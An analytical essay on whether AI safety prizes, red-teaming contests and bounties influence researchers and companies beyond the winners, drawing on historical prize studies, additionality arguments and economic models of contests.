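# Do prizes and contests change AI safety practice beyond the winners?

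## What prizes, contests and bounties are, and how they could affect people who do not win

Prizes, contests and bounties pay people for results, whereas a grant pays them to attempt something. Foundations, companies and governments use all three in AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. They offer money for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), for successful attacks on AI models, and for reports of flaws. The winners get the money, but it is harder to establish whether anyone else works differently as a result. Many sponsors care more about this wider effect, because a few hundred thousand dollars pays only a handful of people and sponsors usually hope to change a field or an industry.

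A contest can produce a good winner without changing anyone else's work. In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator, and Whirlpool won on technical merit the next year. Most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997, however, and Whirlpool sold too few to collect it, according to Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes*. An alignment contest has no such sales requirement, so judges can pick the best of sixty papers and the sponsor can pay its author even if no research group or company changes its plans.

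### Five ways of paying for a result

An inducement prize, often called a challenge prize, is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever reaches a stated goal. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, point out that, unlike with a grant, the sponsor pays only if someone reaches the goal, and does not have to decide beforehand how to reach it or who is best placed to try. This suits a sponsor who knows the goal but not how to reach it. *Pulling on AI safety with money* gives the example of a prize for a cheap security measure that lowers, by some percentage, the risk of someone stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), with independent forecasters as the judges. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that a non-profit called SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million to get the leading AI companies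 to help inspect one another's safety before they deploy their models.

A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work that someone has already done. In AI safety, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000, on top of an earlier $27,000, for existing research on alignment, and in particular on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. A recognition prize is also an inducement when researchers can expect it, and Harms hopes that such awards will become regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim at them each year.

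In a contest, which economists also call a tournament, entrants spend effort competing for rewards that depend on rank or a judge's choice. An entrant can win by being better than the rest, without reaching any fixed standard. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* contrasts competitions that pay the first entrant to hit a target, which favour speed, with those that pay the best entrant by a deadline, which favour quality and novelty but need more complex judging. AI companies sponsor contests of the second sort called red-teaming competitions, in which people try to make AI models break their rules so that developers can measure and fix the weaknesses. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes one that offers $300,000 for prompt injections, which are hostile instructions that an attacker places in material, such as a web page, that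 an AI system reads while doing a task.

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid item that anyone delivers. Submissions are not ranked, so two people who report different flaws both get paid. An AI company runs a bounty when it promises to pay any outsider who reports a working way around its model's safeguards.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price once the product exists. In June 2026 the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* set aside £150 million to buy novel chips for running AI models, if they outperform the current best. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* proposes a similar commitment for safety, in which the buyer would promise to purchase a set number of devices that prevent a data centre from training new AI models while still letting it run existing ones.

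Writers define these categories differently. Kudymowa and colleagues found no accepted typology, and Williams counts advance market commitments as inducement prizes. For studying effects on people who do not win, it is useful to distinguish the categories by how much has to happen before the sponsor pays. An advance market commitment pays only after a buyer takes delivery of the product. An inducement prize can include a similar condition, as the refrigerator prize did. *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* treats that prize as an example of paying for the diffusion of a technology. A research contest normally pays once the judges have read the entries, and what happens afterwards depends on people the sponsor does not control.

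### What counts as safety practice

Safety practice here means the decisions that researchers and companies make about AI safety. Researchers decide which problems to work on. Companies decide which tests to run on a model, which results to publish, and which defences to install, such as a filter that screens web pages for hidden instructions before an AI system acts on them. Companies often publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release.

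Many of these decisions show up outside the contest, in later papers, the next system card or the product. Entry numbers and press coverage do not count as changes in practice, though they may come before one. Someone who enters a weekend competition and then returns to an unrelated job raises the entry count without changing the field's practice. A published result counts as a change in a company's practice only once someone there uses it.

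### Who might feel the effect, and how

The simplest case is the winners, who receive money and a public mark of quality that is often more valuable. Challenge Works reports that teams frequently care less about the money than about a seal of approval that helps them win later work and investment. Winners may well change course as a result, but we would expect that of anyone who received a large sum of money and public recognition.

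Economists use the term "spillover" for an effect on people or organisations that did not win. Entrants who lose can still learn from taking part. Gray Swan, the company behind the $300,000 competition, runs practice challenges for beginners, issues training certificates and invites its best performers to work on real tests of AI systems. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that an undergraduate from outside any technical field could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience. If such a person wins no prize but later tests models for a living, the contest has plausibly changed practice beyond its winners. However, Fredrikson has a business interest in the claim, and an opportunity to learn is weaker evidence of a spillover than a record of what losing entrants did afterwards.

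Entrants pay for their own work until the sponsor picks a winner, so losing also costs them money. Delaney warns that would-be innovators may be too poor or too cautious to finance research on the chance of a prize. The people who learn from losing are therefore likely to be those who could afford to enter without winning. Several teams may also spend months reaching the same intermediate result, each unaware that another already has it.

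Non-entrants are researchers or companies that could have entered a contest and did not. A prize can affect them through prestige and attention, by signalling that a subject is worth a career or a research budget. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers a first prize of $20,000 for work on how AI systems treat one another, with the stated aim of bringing "new voices into the field". Harms directed attention more selectively, choosing people who were actively working on corrigibility but had not yet made their reputations over the best-known names in the field. This might lead readers who had never heard of them to read their papers.

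Delaney worries that a prize may lead people to work on its topic when they would otherwise have done something more important. This is effort crowding, the loss of other valuable work when a reward draws effort to its target. A spillover can therefore be harmful, and a sponsor who counts only the new arrivals in the prize's field will miss the harm.

Non-entrants can also reuse what entrants produce, if entrants publish it. Williams gives a precedent from 1839, when the French government bought the patent on Daguerreotype photography and placed the technique in the public domain. Many technical improvements followed, probably because others no longer had to work out the method for themselves. But Williams also cites several authors who argue that researchers may become secretive while competing for a prize, and that grants may encourage more sharing. Delaney suggests smaller payments along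 the way for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the team shares them. The rules on publication may matter as much to non-entrants as the size of the prize.

The last group is AI companies, which a contest can affect if they adopt a test or a fix that comes out of it. An engineer might add the contest's successful attacks to the tests that a model must pass before release, or install the defence that held up best. Either step takes staff time and computing power, which the contest does not normally pay for, and a defence that makes a model refuse too many requests may annoy customers. SFC's prize is unusual because its goal is to influence how companies behave. Under its plan, an independent auditor leads each inspection, and a rival company supplies extra experts and computing power as a contractor. Millions of dollars are on offer, but the company under inspection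 must still agree to let a competitor help examine its safety.

A prize can have wider effects even when nobody wins it. According to Challenge Works, evaluations of prize programmes often find that the greatest value comes from new networks, policy effects and public awareness, including when the technical goal was not met. Challenge Works has an interest in this finding because it has designed and run more than 100 prizes, and it acknowledges that systematic evidence on cause and effect is still emerging.

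### Why growth after a prize proves little

Suppose that researchers publish 16 papers in one year on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), 24 in the next and 36 in the year after. A foundation sees the growth, decides the subject is promising and announces a prize. Over the following two years the count rises to 54 and then to 81. The number of papers grew by half each year both before and after the announcement, so the prize added nothing. The foundation can still truthfully report that output more than doubled after its announcement, but if it credits the prize for this, it is mistaking the continuation of the trend that led it to offer the prize for an effect of the prize.

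Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the prize, and in this invented case it is zero. In real cases nobody can observe it directly, because nobody can see what would have happened without the prize. Knowing whether anyone won does not help much either. Williams looked at a list of about 200 inducement prizes and found that sponsors had awarded all but a handful, but this does not show how many of the winning technologies would have been developed anyway.

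Sponsors have good reason to pick fields that are already advancing, so it is often hard to tell whether a prize caused the progress that followed. Williams gives the example of the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for fast, cheap and accurate sequencing of human genomes. Several firms were investing in better sequencing before the announcement, and the sponsors may have shared the general view of which technology would be most useful. An observer could therefore have learned very little about the prize's effect from the appearance of a successful sequencing machine.

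It is also not enough to ask whether a result would have happened without the prize. Williams also considers whether the prize produced the result sooner or led to a better version. She uses vaccines to show why speed can be worth paying for. Poor countries have often received new vaccines 10 to 15 years after rich ones, so a commitment that shortens the wait can save many lives even if the vaccine would have reached them eventually. The same reasoning applies when a company adopts a safety test before releasing a model rather than a year afterward.

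A convincing comparison needs a second field that had a similar trend before the announcement and got no prize. Suppose a neighbouring subject had 32, 48 and 72 papers in the same first three years, then 108 and 162 in the next two. It also grew by half each year, so the comparison correctly shows no effect. If the prize field had instead reached 100 papers in the fifth year, 19 of them would count as additional, because the trend alone would have produced 81.

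The second field must also be unaffected by the prize, which is hard to ensure when the prize is being studied for its spillovers. If 12 of those 19 papers came from people who left the neighbouring subject, that subject might publish 150 papers in the fifth year instead of 162. An analyst who used its growth as the baseline would then expect only 75 papers in the prize field and credit the prize with 25, when it actually added 19 there and only 7 across the two fields. Williams notes a similar problem with vaccines, where a commitment to one may shift donors' money to or from another, and suggests that vaccines from earlier periods may make safer comparisons.

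Assigning prizes at random removes much of the guesswork about what would have happened without them. A foundation with ten suitable problems could choose five at random, offer prizes for those, and follow all ten for some years. It would need to count work done outside the contest, since entries are partly a response to the prize money, and to watch for researchers moving between the ten problems. Where random assignment is impossible, Williams recommends asking whether the prize still looks worthwhile under a range of reasonable assumptions about what would have happened without it.

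The effect of contests is even harder to isolate among AI companies, because there are few of them and they often sponsor the contests. Fredrikson told Kahn that AI developers have made their models substantially more robust since Gray Swan's first public competition in September 2024, when clever attackers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The contests may have contributed, but over the same period companies began to sell AI systems that browse the web and act for their users, which gave them a strong commercial reason to stop prompt injection even without contests. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all helped fund the $300,000 contest, so they evidently thought the problem important before it began. A better test would be to check whether one company's defences improved more against the attacks a contest covered than against similar attacks it left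 out, and whether the improvement began only after the company's engineers had seen the results. Even this test would fail if the company had installed a general defence that blocked both kinds of attack equally well.

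## The case that a prize can move a whole research field

People who run prizes often argue that the announcement matters at least as much as the award, because it reaches people who will never enter. Challenge Works calls prizes "a powerful signal that can direct scientific attention and resources toward targeted areas". It adds that historical prizes increased invention in their target areas without reducing it elsewhere, and that teams have sometimes spent a combined ten times the purse trying to win. If so, a sponsor who rewards one team can change the work of hundreds of other people.

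In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, assessed the idea of a heavily advertised contest that would pay tens of millions of dollars, or even $1 billion, for solutions to open problems in AI alignment. The assessor hoped it would draw prominent mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists into the field and give it more prestige. The best evidence that prizes can have such an effect comes from Victorian farm machinery and the growth of modern scientific topics.

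### Farm machinery, 1839 to 1939

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held its show in a different town almost every year. A year before each show, the society published a list of the machines it wanted and the money and medals it would give for the best. Its engineers then tested the entries, sending reaping machines into the fields at harvest time and measuring how much force it took to pull each plough. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 inventions, and the society made 1,986 awards.

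To find out whether the prizes led to more invention, the economists searched the titles of over 900,000 British patents for keywords that identified ploughs, harvesting machinery, dairy equipment and seven other categories. They checked whether a category had more patents in years when the society had announced prizes for it, after allowing for the category's own trend and for anything that affected all categories in the same year. Many patents are worth little, so for 1853 to 1880 they also separately counted patents whose owners had paid a £50 fee to keep them in force beyond the third year.

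Between 1856 and 1872, the society offered prizes in a strict rotation. Implements for tillage and drainage were eligible one year, machines for cultivating and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and animal feed the year after that. The society had set this order in 1855, so it could not have timed prizes to match what inventors were already improving, for example by bringing the reaper prizes forward after a sudden rush of work on reapers. The comparison would mislead only if invention happened to follow the same three-year cycle for some other reason, which is hard to believe.

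In the rotation years, each extra medal on the list was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, and each extra gold medal with 12% to 16% more. For renewed patents, the increases were 18% for a medal of any kind and 23% for a gold. Doubling the prize money raised the number of patents by less than 1%. When the economists controlled for the cash on offer in the same category, the only medal effect that remained statistically significant was that of gold medals on all patents.

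The evidence is much weaker outside those years. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically detectable effect of either money or medals on patents over the whole century. This counts against the prizes, because chasing fashionable technologies would have made them look more effective than they were. The economists suggest that the rotation gave inventors longer notice, and that prize lists may have carried less news as communications improved. The favourable result also comes from only 17 years and few gold medals. The surviving lists contain 16 for the entire century, and at least five of those came after the rotation ended.

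The small size of the cash prizes helps explain why medals did more than cash. In a sample of 662 winning machines, the average prize was £9.70 and the average selling price of a single machine was £30.25, so winners could not have recovered their development costs from the prize. But they could advertise the society's approval to farmers who had no means of testing the machines themselves. The entry figures support this explanation. Doubling the number of cash prizes in a category drew about 23% more entrants, whereas raising their average value drew slightly fewer, so even a small cash prize apparently served as a certificate of the society's approval. The society also protected the value of its medals by withholding them. In 1877 its judges decided that no sheaf-binding machine deserved the gold, and a year later they awarded it to an improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus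 McCormick. The exact advantage of medals over cash remains uncertain, because the society tended to put up extra money where it offered a gold medal.

The extra patents would matter less if inventors had simply moved from one kind of machine to another. Brunt and colleagues looked for this by following people who entered or patented more than once, and found no significant sign that prizes made them switch categories. The test was too weak to establish that the prizes raised total invention, although Challenge Works takes the result as confirmation that they did. Only 95 of the entrants ever switched. Among them, the central estimate was that a gold medal raised the odds of switching by between 50% and 100%, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from no effect. The test also covered only the agricultural categories, so it could not detect an inventor who had given up work on,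 say, textile machinery.

The economists also repeated the analysis using only patents by inventors who had never entered the society's competitions, which is a more direct check on whether prizes affect people who do not win. A gold medal was associated with 36% more renewed patents in this group, compared with 23% among all inventors. The non-entrants had no chance of the medal, so the most likely explanation is the one the economists give, that inventors learned from the prize list where they could make money. Few other studies measure a prize's effect on non-entrants.

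Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that inventors knew when their category would come round and may have held back finished work until then. Suppose a category would normally produce 100 patents a year. If inventors delayed some, it might produce 95, 95 and then 110 in the medal year. The medal year would look 16% better than the others, although the three-year total would still be 300. Inventors may also have patented more of their ideas for fear that rivals at the show would copy them. Brunt and colleagues reply that their method could equally understate the effect, because inventors never patented most of the machines they entered and because the method does not count any patents that the prizes inspired in other years.

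### How scientific topics grow after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied recognition prizes on a far larger scale. They linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. This gives about four topics per award, so the prizewinning topics include a winner's wider interests as well as the work the committee meant to honour.

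They matched each of these topics with five others from the same discipline that had not won a prize. They chose matches whose growth was statistically indistinguishable from the prizewinning topic's in each of the ten years before the award, on six measures: papers, citations, citations of the topic's leading scientists, scientists who continued to publish on it, newcomers, and "stars" (scientists among the most cited 5% in the discipline). This deals with the simplest form of the problem Williams raised about prizes for fields that are already advancing, because if a topic's earlier growth had merely continued after the prize, its matches should have kept pace.

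Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics produced about 40% more papers than their matches. They also had 33% more citations, 37% more newcomers and 47% more stars, and they kept 55% more of their existing scientists. For each measure, Jin and colleagues took the logarithm of the prizewinning topic's figure and subtracted the logarithm of the average for its matches, which gave a difference of 0.335 for papers. The gap opened in the year after the prize and was still widening a decade later. Nearly half of the newcomers were at the start of their careers, so the growth did not come only from established researchers changing subject.

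Kudymowa and colleagues rely heavily on these findings, and Challenge Works treats them as showing that prizes accelerate topics. Jin and colleagues are more careful and call their test non-causal. Matching topics on past growth does not account for what a prize committee knows about their prospects. Experts may recognise that a new technique will make a topic grow before this appears in any count of papers. The topic would then grow faster than its matches even without a prize. Growth was greatest after prizes for recent work, which fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that prizes attract people.

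Data on research grants make it less likely that foresight explains the whole gap, at least in medicine. Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 of the topics that had money from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Before the award, the prizewinning topics had received no more of this money than their matches, and their funding did not rise afterwards. Grant reviewers also try to spot promising subjects, so if experts had widely foreseen the boom, the grants might have shown some sign of it.

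Despite the favorable averages, only about 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matches, where chance alone would give 50%, so a sponsor could not count on growth in any single case. Some of the growth probably came at the expense of other work, since more than half of the newcomers had already been publishing on something else. Kudymowa and colleagues cite research by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart which found that scientists working close to a prizewinner's subject lost citations after the award. The extra attention to the winner made up for this loss only in neglected fields. An advocate of alignment prizes could point to that exception, since few people worked on alignment in 2022.

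### From recognition to contests announced in advance

Committees give recognition prizes for topics in which somebody has already succeeded. Other researchers learn that progress on the topic is possible and that their profession will honour it. When a sponsor announces a contest for an unsolved problem, they learn only that the sponsor wants a solution, and they may reasonably doubt that one is within reach. So even if prizes caused all the growth that Jin and colleagues measured, announcing a contest might not have a similar effect.

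Evidence on modern contests is thin. *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?* (Davis and Davis, 2004) found no systematic account of their spillovers. The paper's history of early aviation shows why one success story is weak evidence. Aviation attracted more prizes than any other technical area, but the Wright brothers, who made the first powered flight in 1903, were not competing for any of them and refused to enter contests for years afterwards. Later prizes rewarded important advances, including the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and made their winners famous, but it is much harder to tell from such a history whether they also drew other people into aviation.

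A 2021 thesis by Sigurdson, summarised by Kudymowa and colleagues, comes closer to an answer. It covers the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars that an American military research agency had announced in advance. Sigurdson compared scientists who took part with similar scientists who did not, more than 1,600 people in all. Over the next ten years, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors each year and more often worked with people from other disciplines. Most participants did not win, so this is evidence of a lasting effect on losers. But people who volunteer for a large team project may already be more inclined to collaborate. The study also could not measure any effect on non-participants, because it used them as the comparison group.

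The farm machinery study therefore remains the best evidence that a contest announced in advance can influence non-entrants. Kudymowa and colleagues trust it enough to believe that the effect was positive, but doubt that results from agricultural prizes in Victorian England apply to a modern contest. They found the evidence for recognition prizes stronger and recommended a closer look at them. In AI safety, Harms's awards for existing work on corrigibility resemble the recognition prizes associated with the fastest growth, since his awards are specialised and honour fairly recent research. A large contest for an unsolved alignment problem resembles those prizes much less.

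### What it means when teams spend more than the purse

Organisers often measure a prize by how much entrants spend on it. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first privately built craft to carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. According to Brunt and colleagues, the 26 competing teams spent more than $100 million in total. The Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, a $2 million competition for reusable rocket-powered vehicles, attracted about $20 million. Challenge Works counts this tenfold return among the central effects of prizes and explains that teams were also competing for credibility and future customers. The Ansari winner secured a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic soon afterwards.

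The figures are rough. Kudymowa and colleagues collected ratios from 2 to 50 without checking them, and one of their sources put the Ansari ratio at 40 instead of 10. Their best guess for the average large prize was between 2 and 10, and they suspected that researchers seldom study prizes that attracted little spending. At least one of their ratios is wrong. They say that developing a machine for the English agricultural shows cost three times the reward, but the figure they cite compares the reward with the selling price of one finished machine.

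A more serious problem is that the ratio counts all spending, whether or not the prize caused it. Workshop notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare mention that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for the winning Ansari craft. Someone that rich and that interested in spaceflight might have paid for it without a prize. A study by Luciano Kay, summarised by Challenge Works, found that the Ansari prize accelerated research already under way. If the teams would have spent $70 million of their $100 million anyway, the prize brought in $30 million, or three times the purse. The Lunar Lander Challenge is a better example for the organisers, because Kay found that nobody had been actively developing such vehicles before it began.

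Spending is also a cost. If ten teams each pay to discover that the same engine design fails, the ratio goes up, but the field learns no more than it would have from one team. Organisers reply that several attempts are worth paying for when nobody knows which approach will work. Of the 26 Ansari teams, 18 came from outside the traditional industry, and Kay credits such newcomers with simpler and cheaper designs. This is a good reason to want many entrants, but the ratio doesn't measure the variety of their ideas or anything about people who never entered.

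Expecting similar sums in alignment research would also be risky. Spacecraft builders could hope for investors, sponsors and paying passengers, whereas a researcher who proves something about how AI systems behave may have nothing to sell, even if the proof is valuable to everyone. Thomas Kalil, a leading American advocate of prizes whom Kudymowa and colleagues quote, attributes high spending partly to companies seeking publicity and to wealthy people who want a place in history. He adds that most areas of science and technology are unlikely to attract such interest.

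### A very large prize for alignment

The Rethink Priorities assessment tried to quantify what an alignment prize might achieve. Its author spent about 16 hours on it, had no earlier experience with prizes and called the result very preliminary. The author started from a guess that people had so far spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety research. For comparison, the author estimated that the Millennium Prizes, which have offered rewards since 2000 for solving seven famous math problems, had attracted 7 million hours of work in about 20 years.

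The author's middle estimate was that an alignment prize would do one-fortieth as well as the Millennium Prizes and bring in 175,000 hours of work, adding roughly 5% to the total the field had ever received. The author gave a 5% chance to a prize one-quarter as successful as the Millennium Prizes, which would bring in 1.75 million hours and increase the total by about half. With a $1 billion purse, each hour would cost about $5,700 in the middle case and $570 in the optimistic one. The author suspected that $100 million would attract almost as many people, at a much lower cost per hour. Even so, the author thought the prize worth running only if it had a reasonable chance of producing solutions that nobody would otherwise find, or if it greatly expanded the field's reach and prestige.

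The 7 million hours are the weakest part of this calculation. The author took someone else's estimate of the time spent on one of the seven problems, P versus NP, and multiplied it by seven. But mathematicians were working on these problems long before anyone offered $1 million for them, and many would have continued without the money. If the prizes accounted for only a tenth of those hours, the middle estimate for alignment drops to about 17,500 hours, or half of one per cent, and the cost of each hour rises to about $57,000. The author later accepted a related criticism from Oliver Zhang, who pointed out that much of the Millennium Prizes' appeal comes from their standing among mathematicians, which a new prize would lack.

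Marie Buhl, a colleague of the author, argued that unless a large share of the entrants were new to alignment, the contest would merely move existing researchers towards certain problems. The author responded by proposing to aim the contest at brilliant people in other fields and to choose questions they could take up without years of preparation. Some of them might then stay after the contest ended. The results for non-entrants at the English shows make this kind of response believable, but those inventors could sell what they made to farmers, whereas a mathematician who moves into alignment may have to give up a secure line of work for a less established one.

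The amount of prize money may matter less than advocates of a billion-dollar prize suppose. Kudymowa and colleagues report only a weak link between a prize's cash value and the attention it gets. The Rethink Priorities author agreed that money alone would not make a prize prestigious and suggested recruiting eminent judges and sponsors, much as the agricultural society did with its medals. Another suggestion was to replace one enormous contest with several of about $10 million, each designed for a different group, such as philosophers or machine learning researchers.

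The crowding of effort that worries Delaney would do most harm if the sponsor of a very large prize picked a poor question. The author proposed waiting for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accepted, that the intended entrants liked and that a committed sceptic had tried to pick apart. The author was unsure whether such a question existed yet. Two other objections went without a good answer. Newcomers might end up making AI systems more powerful instead of safer, and the same money might achieve more as large salaries for people working on alignment full-time.

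Zhang told the author that participation in smaller prizes run by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had depended heavily on whether the topic belonged to mainstream research. The author concluded that a sponsor should probably wait until a well-cited paper had set out a problem before offering a huge prize for it. By then, other researchers would already be citing the paper and perhaps working on the problem, which would make it harder to isolate the prize's own effect.

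## The case that prizes mostly pay for work that would have been done anyway

A sponsor who offers a prize only once a problem is well known will pay some people who were already working on it. The economic historian Zorina Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, argues that several of the most celebrated prizes in history did this. She re-examined the original stories, the records of two prize-giving societies, and data on thousands of inventors and exhibits, and concluded that the history of innovation prizes is "a cautionary tale". Other research suggests that even when prizes change what people pay attention to, the winners' neighbours may lose out.

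### Famous prizes that prove less than they seem to

Somebody might have found a way to measure longitude at sea even if the British Parliament had not offered a reward for one in 1714. Advocates of prizes often cite the case, in which John Harrison, a poor and uneducated clockmaker, now gets the credit for solving the problem. Challenge Works credits the prize with "critical advances in naval navigation". But Khan points out that people had been working on longitude for more than a century before 1714. Spain, Venice and Holland had all put up money, got nothing usable and eventually stopped. Large profits also awaited anyone who found an answer, with or without Parliament's reward.

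The prize was also badly run, and nobody officially won it. By Khan's count, Harrison waited 47 years for compensation, which came from outside the board in charge. Over its lifetime, the board spent about £53,000 on awards and almost as much on salaries and other expenses.

This doesn't settle whether the prize sped up the work. Harrison may have taken up the problem because of the reward he later struggled to collect. Khan accepts that an offer could motivate inventors even if the sponsor never pays, but she thinks this may work only once, because inventors who see a sponsor withhold a reward will trust the next offer less.

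Margarine is a clearer case of a prize for work already in progress. Napoleon III offered money for a cheap substitute for butter, and Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès won it, but inventors in many countries were already looking for one. Mège-Mouriès also took out patents, and the buyers of his Dutch and American rights made the improvements that turned his invention into a commercial product. Similarly, in 1863 two American makers of billiard tables offered $10,000 for a replacement for ivory balls. John Wesley Hyatt developed one, building on work that others had already patented. Their firm never paid him the prize, and he earned far more than that from his own companies.

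Khan also corrects the claim by Williams and other economists that the French government bought Daguerre's patent for the public. Daguerre had no French patent. He told the French legislature that the law could not protect his process and that it would stay secret unless the state paid for it. With an influential politician lobbying for him, he obtained a pension of 10,000 francs a year for life, and meanwhile he patented the process in England through an agent. Khan concludes that inventors will put their effort into lobbying when politicians decide what they get. But she agrees that the method spread quickly once it was public, so people who won nothing benefited from the French payment, at least until a rival English process displaced Daguerre's.

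### Societies, judges and medals

The records of organisations that gave prizes year after year are more informative than anecdotes, which anyone can pick to suit an argument. The Society for the Encouragement of National Industry, founded in Paris in 1801, published an annual list of problems with a cash prize for each. By 1820 it had offered 184,000 francs and paid out 41.6% of that. Some problems attracted no entries, and others turned out to have been solved elsewhere. Unclaimed prizes cost a sponsor little money, but an advocate who counts only the prizes that were won will overestimate how well prizes work.

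The Royal Society of Arts in London did not allow its prizewinners to patent their inventions, so, according to Khan, people with valuable ideas took out patents and people with minor ones applied to the society. Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, and the society gave its gold medal for a small improvement on it. Up to 1782, manufacturing received only 7.3% of the society's payments, while the "polite arts", which included watercolours and sculpture, received 32.5%. The awards had some successes, such as prompting landowners to plant more than 20 million trees, but by the mid-nineteenth century the society had turned from inducement prizes to campaigning for stronger patent laws.

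Khan then looked at the people behind Britain's great inventions from before the Second World War and found that fewer than 40% had received any award. An elite education doubled an inventor's chance of winning one, while scientific or technical training made no significant difference. Inventors with patents were also more likely to win prizes, so many winners already had a commercial reason to invent. She infers from this that the prizes added little incentive.

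Her largest sample covers about 20,000 entries to industrial fairs in nineteenth-century American cities. She matched the entries to patent records and the entrants to the census. In 1860 the average exhibitor owned almost twice as much personal property as the average patentee, and wealthier exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals. She could explain hardly any of the remaining variation in who won.

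She also tested for spillovers. Where inventors took out patents, nearby counties later produced more inventions, both patented and unpatented, but she found no such pattern around prizewinning exhibits. Her explanation is that a patent had to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, whereas a fair only displayed the object.

This is good evidence against medals for finished products, but much weaker evidence about inducement prizes, because a medal for whatever people bring to a fair cannot direct anyone towards a particular problem. It also compares prizes with patents, whereas a sponsor wants to know how a prize compares with no prize. A search for effects in nearby counties would also miss ideas that travelled further, for example through trade journals.

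Khan believes the faults come from having a committee administer rewards at all, so better management would fix only some of them. A patent examiner judges whether an invention meets a technical standard, and buyers then decide what it is worth. Prize judges decide both, often in private and with no right of appeal. Even competent judges applied inconsistent standards, and many juries responded to lobbying or chose the entrant with the best reputation.

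But she makes an exception for cases where the market pays far less for an invention than it is worth to society, as with vaccines for tropical diseases. Much alignment research falls under that exception, so its sponsors will usually have to choose between a prize and a grant, and committees award both.

### What a sponsor has to know to set the right prize

The economist Brian Wright gave the sceptics a more formal argument in *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), which compares patents, prizes and research contracts. According to Williams's summary, a prize or a contract normally beats a patent if the sponsor knows as much as the researchers about what a project will cost and what it is worth. A patent holder can charge a high price, so some people go without the product even though they would have paid more than it cost to make. The taxes that fund a prize also do some economic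 harm, but usually less, because they spread the cost over many more people than the product's buyers.

When researchers know more than the sponsor about the costs and value of the work, a sponsor that has to fix the reward in advance may offer a large reward for something trivial or too little for something important. By contrast, a firm deciding whether to pursue a patentable idea uses its own knowledge of costs and customers, and drops projects that aren't worth doing.

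Even a sponsor who knows exactly what a solution is worth can set the wrong prize, because several teams will compete for it. Suppose a solution is worth $10 million to society, each team must spend $1 million on an attempt, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. With three teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. On average they produce $8.75 million of value for $3 million, a net gain of $5.75 million, the highest for any number of teams.

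Suppose the sponsor offers the full $10 million, and that if several teams succeed, each has an equal chance of being paid. Teams will keep joining as long as they expect to win more than the $1 million they spend, so nine will enter. A solution is then almost certain, but the teams have spent $9 million on it, and the net gain is only about $1 million. Challenge Works, summarising Wright, notes that racing teams keep their intermediate findings secret. If so, their attempts are likely to overlap, which would waste even more.

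A prize of $4 million would attract just three teams. But to choose that figure, the sponsor must know how much an attempt costs and how likely it is to work. If the chance of success is actually 20%, a team entering alone would spend $1 million for an expected prize of $800,000, so nobody would enter, even though an attempt would have been worth $2 million on average.

According to Challenge Works' summary of Wright's model, prizes suit problems that are harder than routine work but not long shots, and for which capable researchers are fairly scarce. Contracts are better for predictable work. Alignment researchers are scarce, but many of the field's central problems look more like long shots, and a sponsor would struggle to put even a rough price on a partial solution.

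Defenders of prizes have answers to this. Challenge Works says that sponsors can learn much of what they need by consulting experts and users before setting the terms. It also cites Curtis Taylor, who showed that a sponsor can limit duplication by charging an entry fee or shortlisting teams. And most modern prizes let winners keep their patents, so the sponsor can pay for meeting a measurable target while the market rewards qualities that are hard to write into the rules. Keeping a patent is of little use, though, when the research has no buyers.

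### Prizes that draw attention away from neighbouring work

A prize that changes behaviour can still fail to help a field if it only moves attention around. The best test of this is *Status Spillovers*, by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart. They studied 393 biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment brings research money and is one of the highest mid-career honours for an American life scientist.

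The economists excluded the winners' own papers and looked at 23,336 papers on closely related subjects, which they call neighbours. They identified these using a similarity score from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They paired each neighbour with a random paper, unrelated to the winner's work, from the same journal issue. Every paper had appeared before the award, so the award could not have affected its quality.

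Citations to the two groups followed almost the same trend until the appointments. Afterwards, the neighbouring papers received about 7% fewer citations a year than expected from the comparison papers, and the gap kept widening. The loss was concentrated among the papers closest to the winner's work, and papers that were already at least seven years old lost no citations. Papers by the winner's past collaborators also lost none, but papers by people who first collaborated with the winner after the appointment did. This suggests that readers were responding to the award and to the connections they could see.

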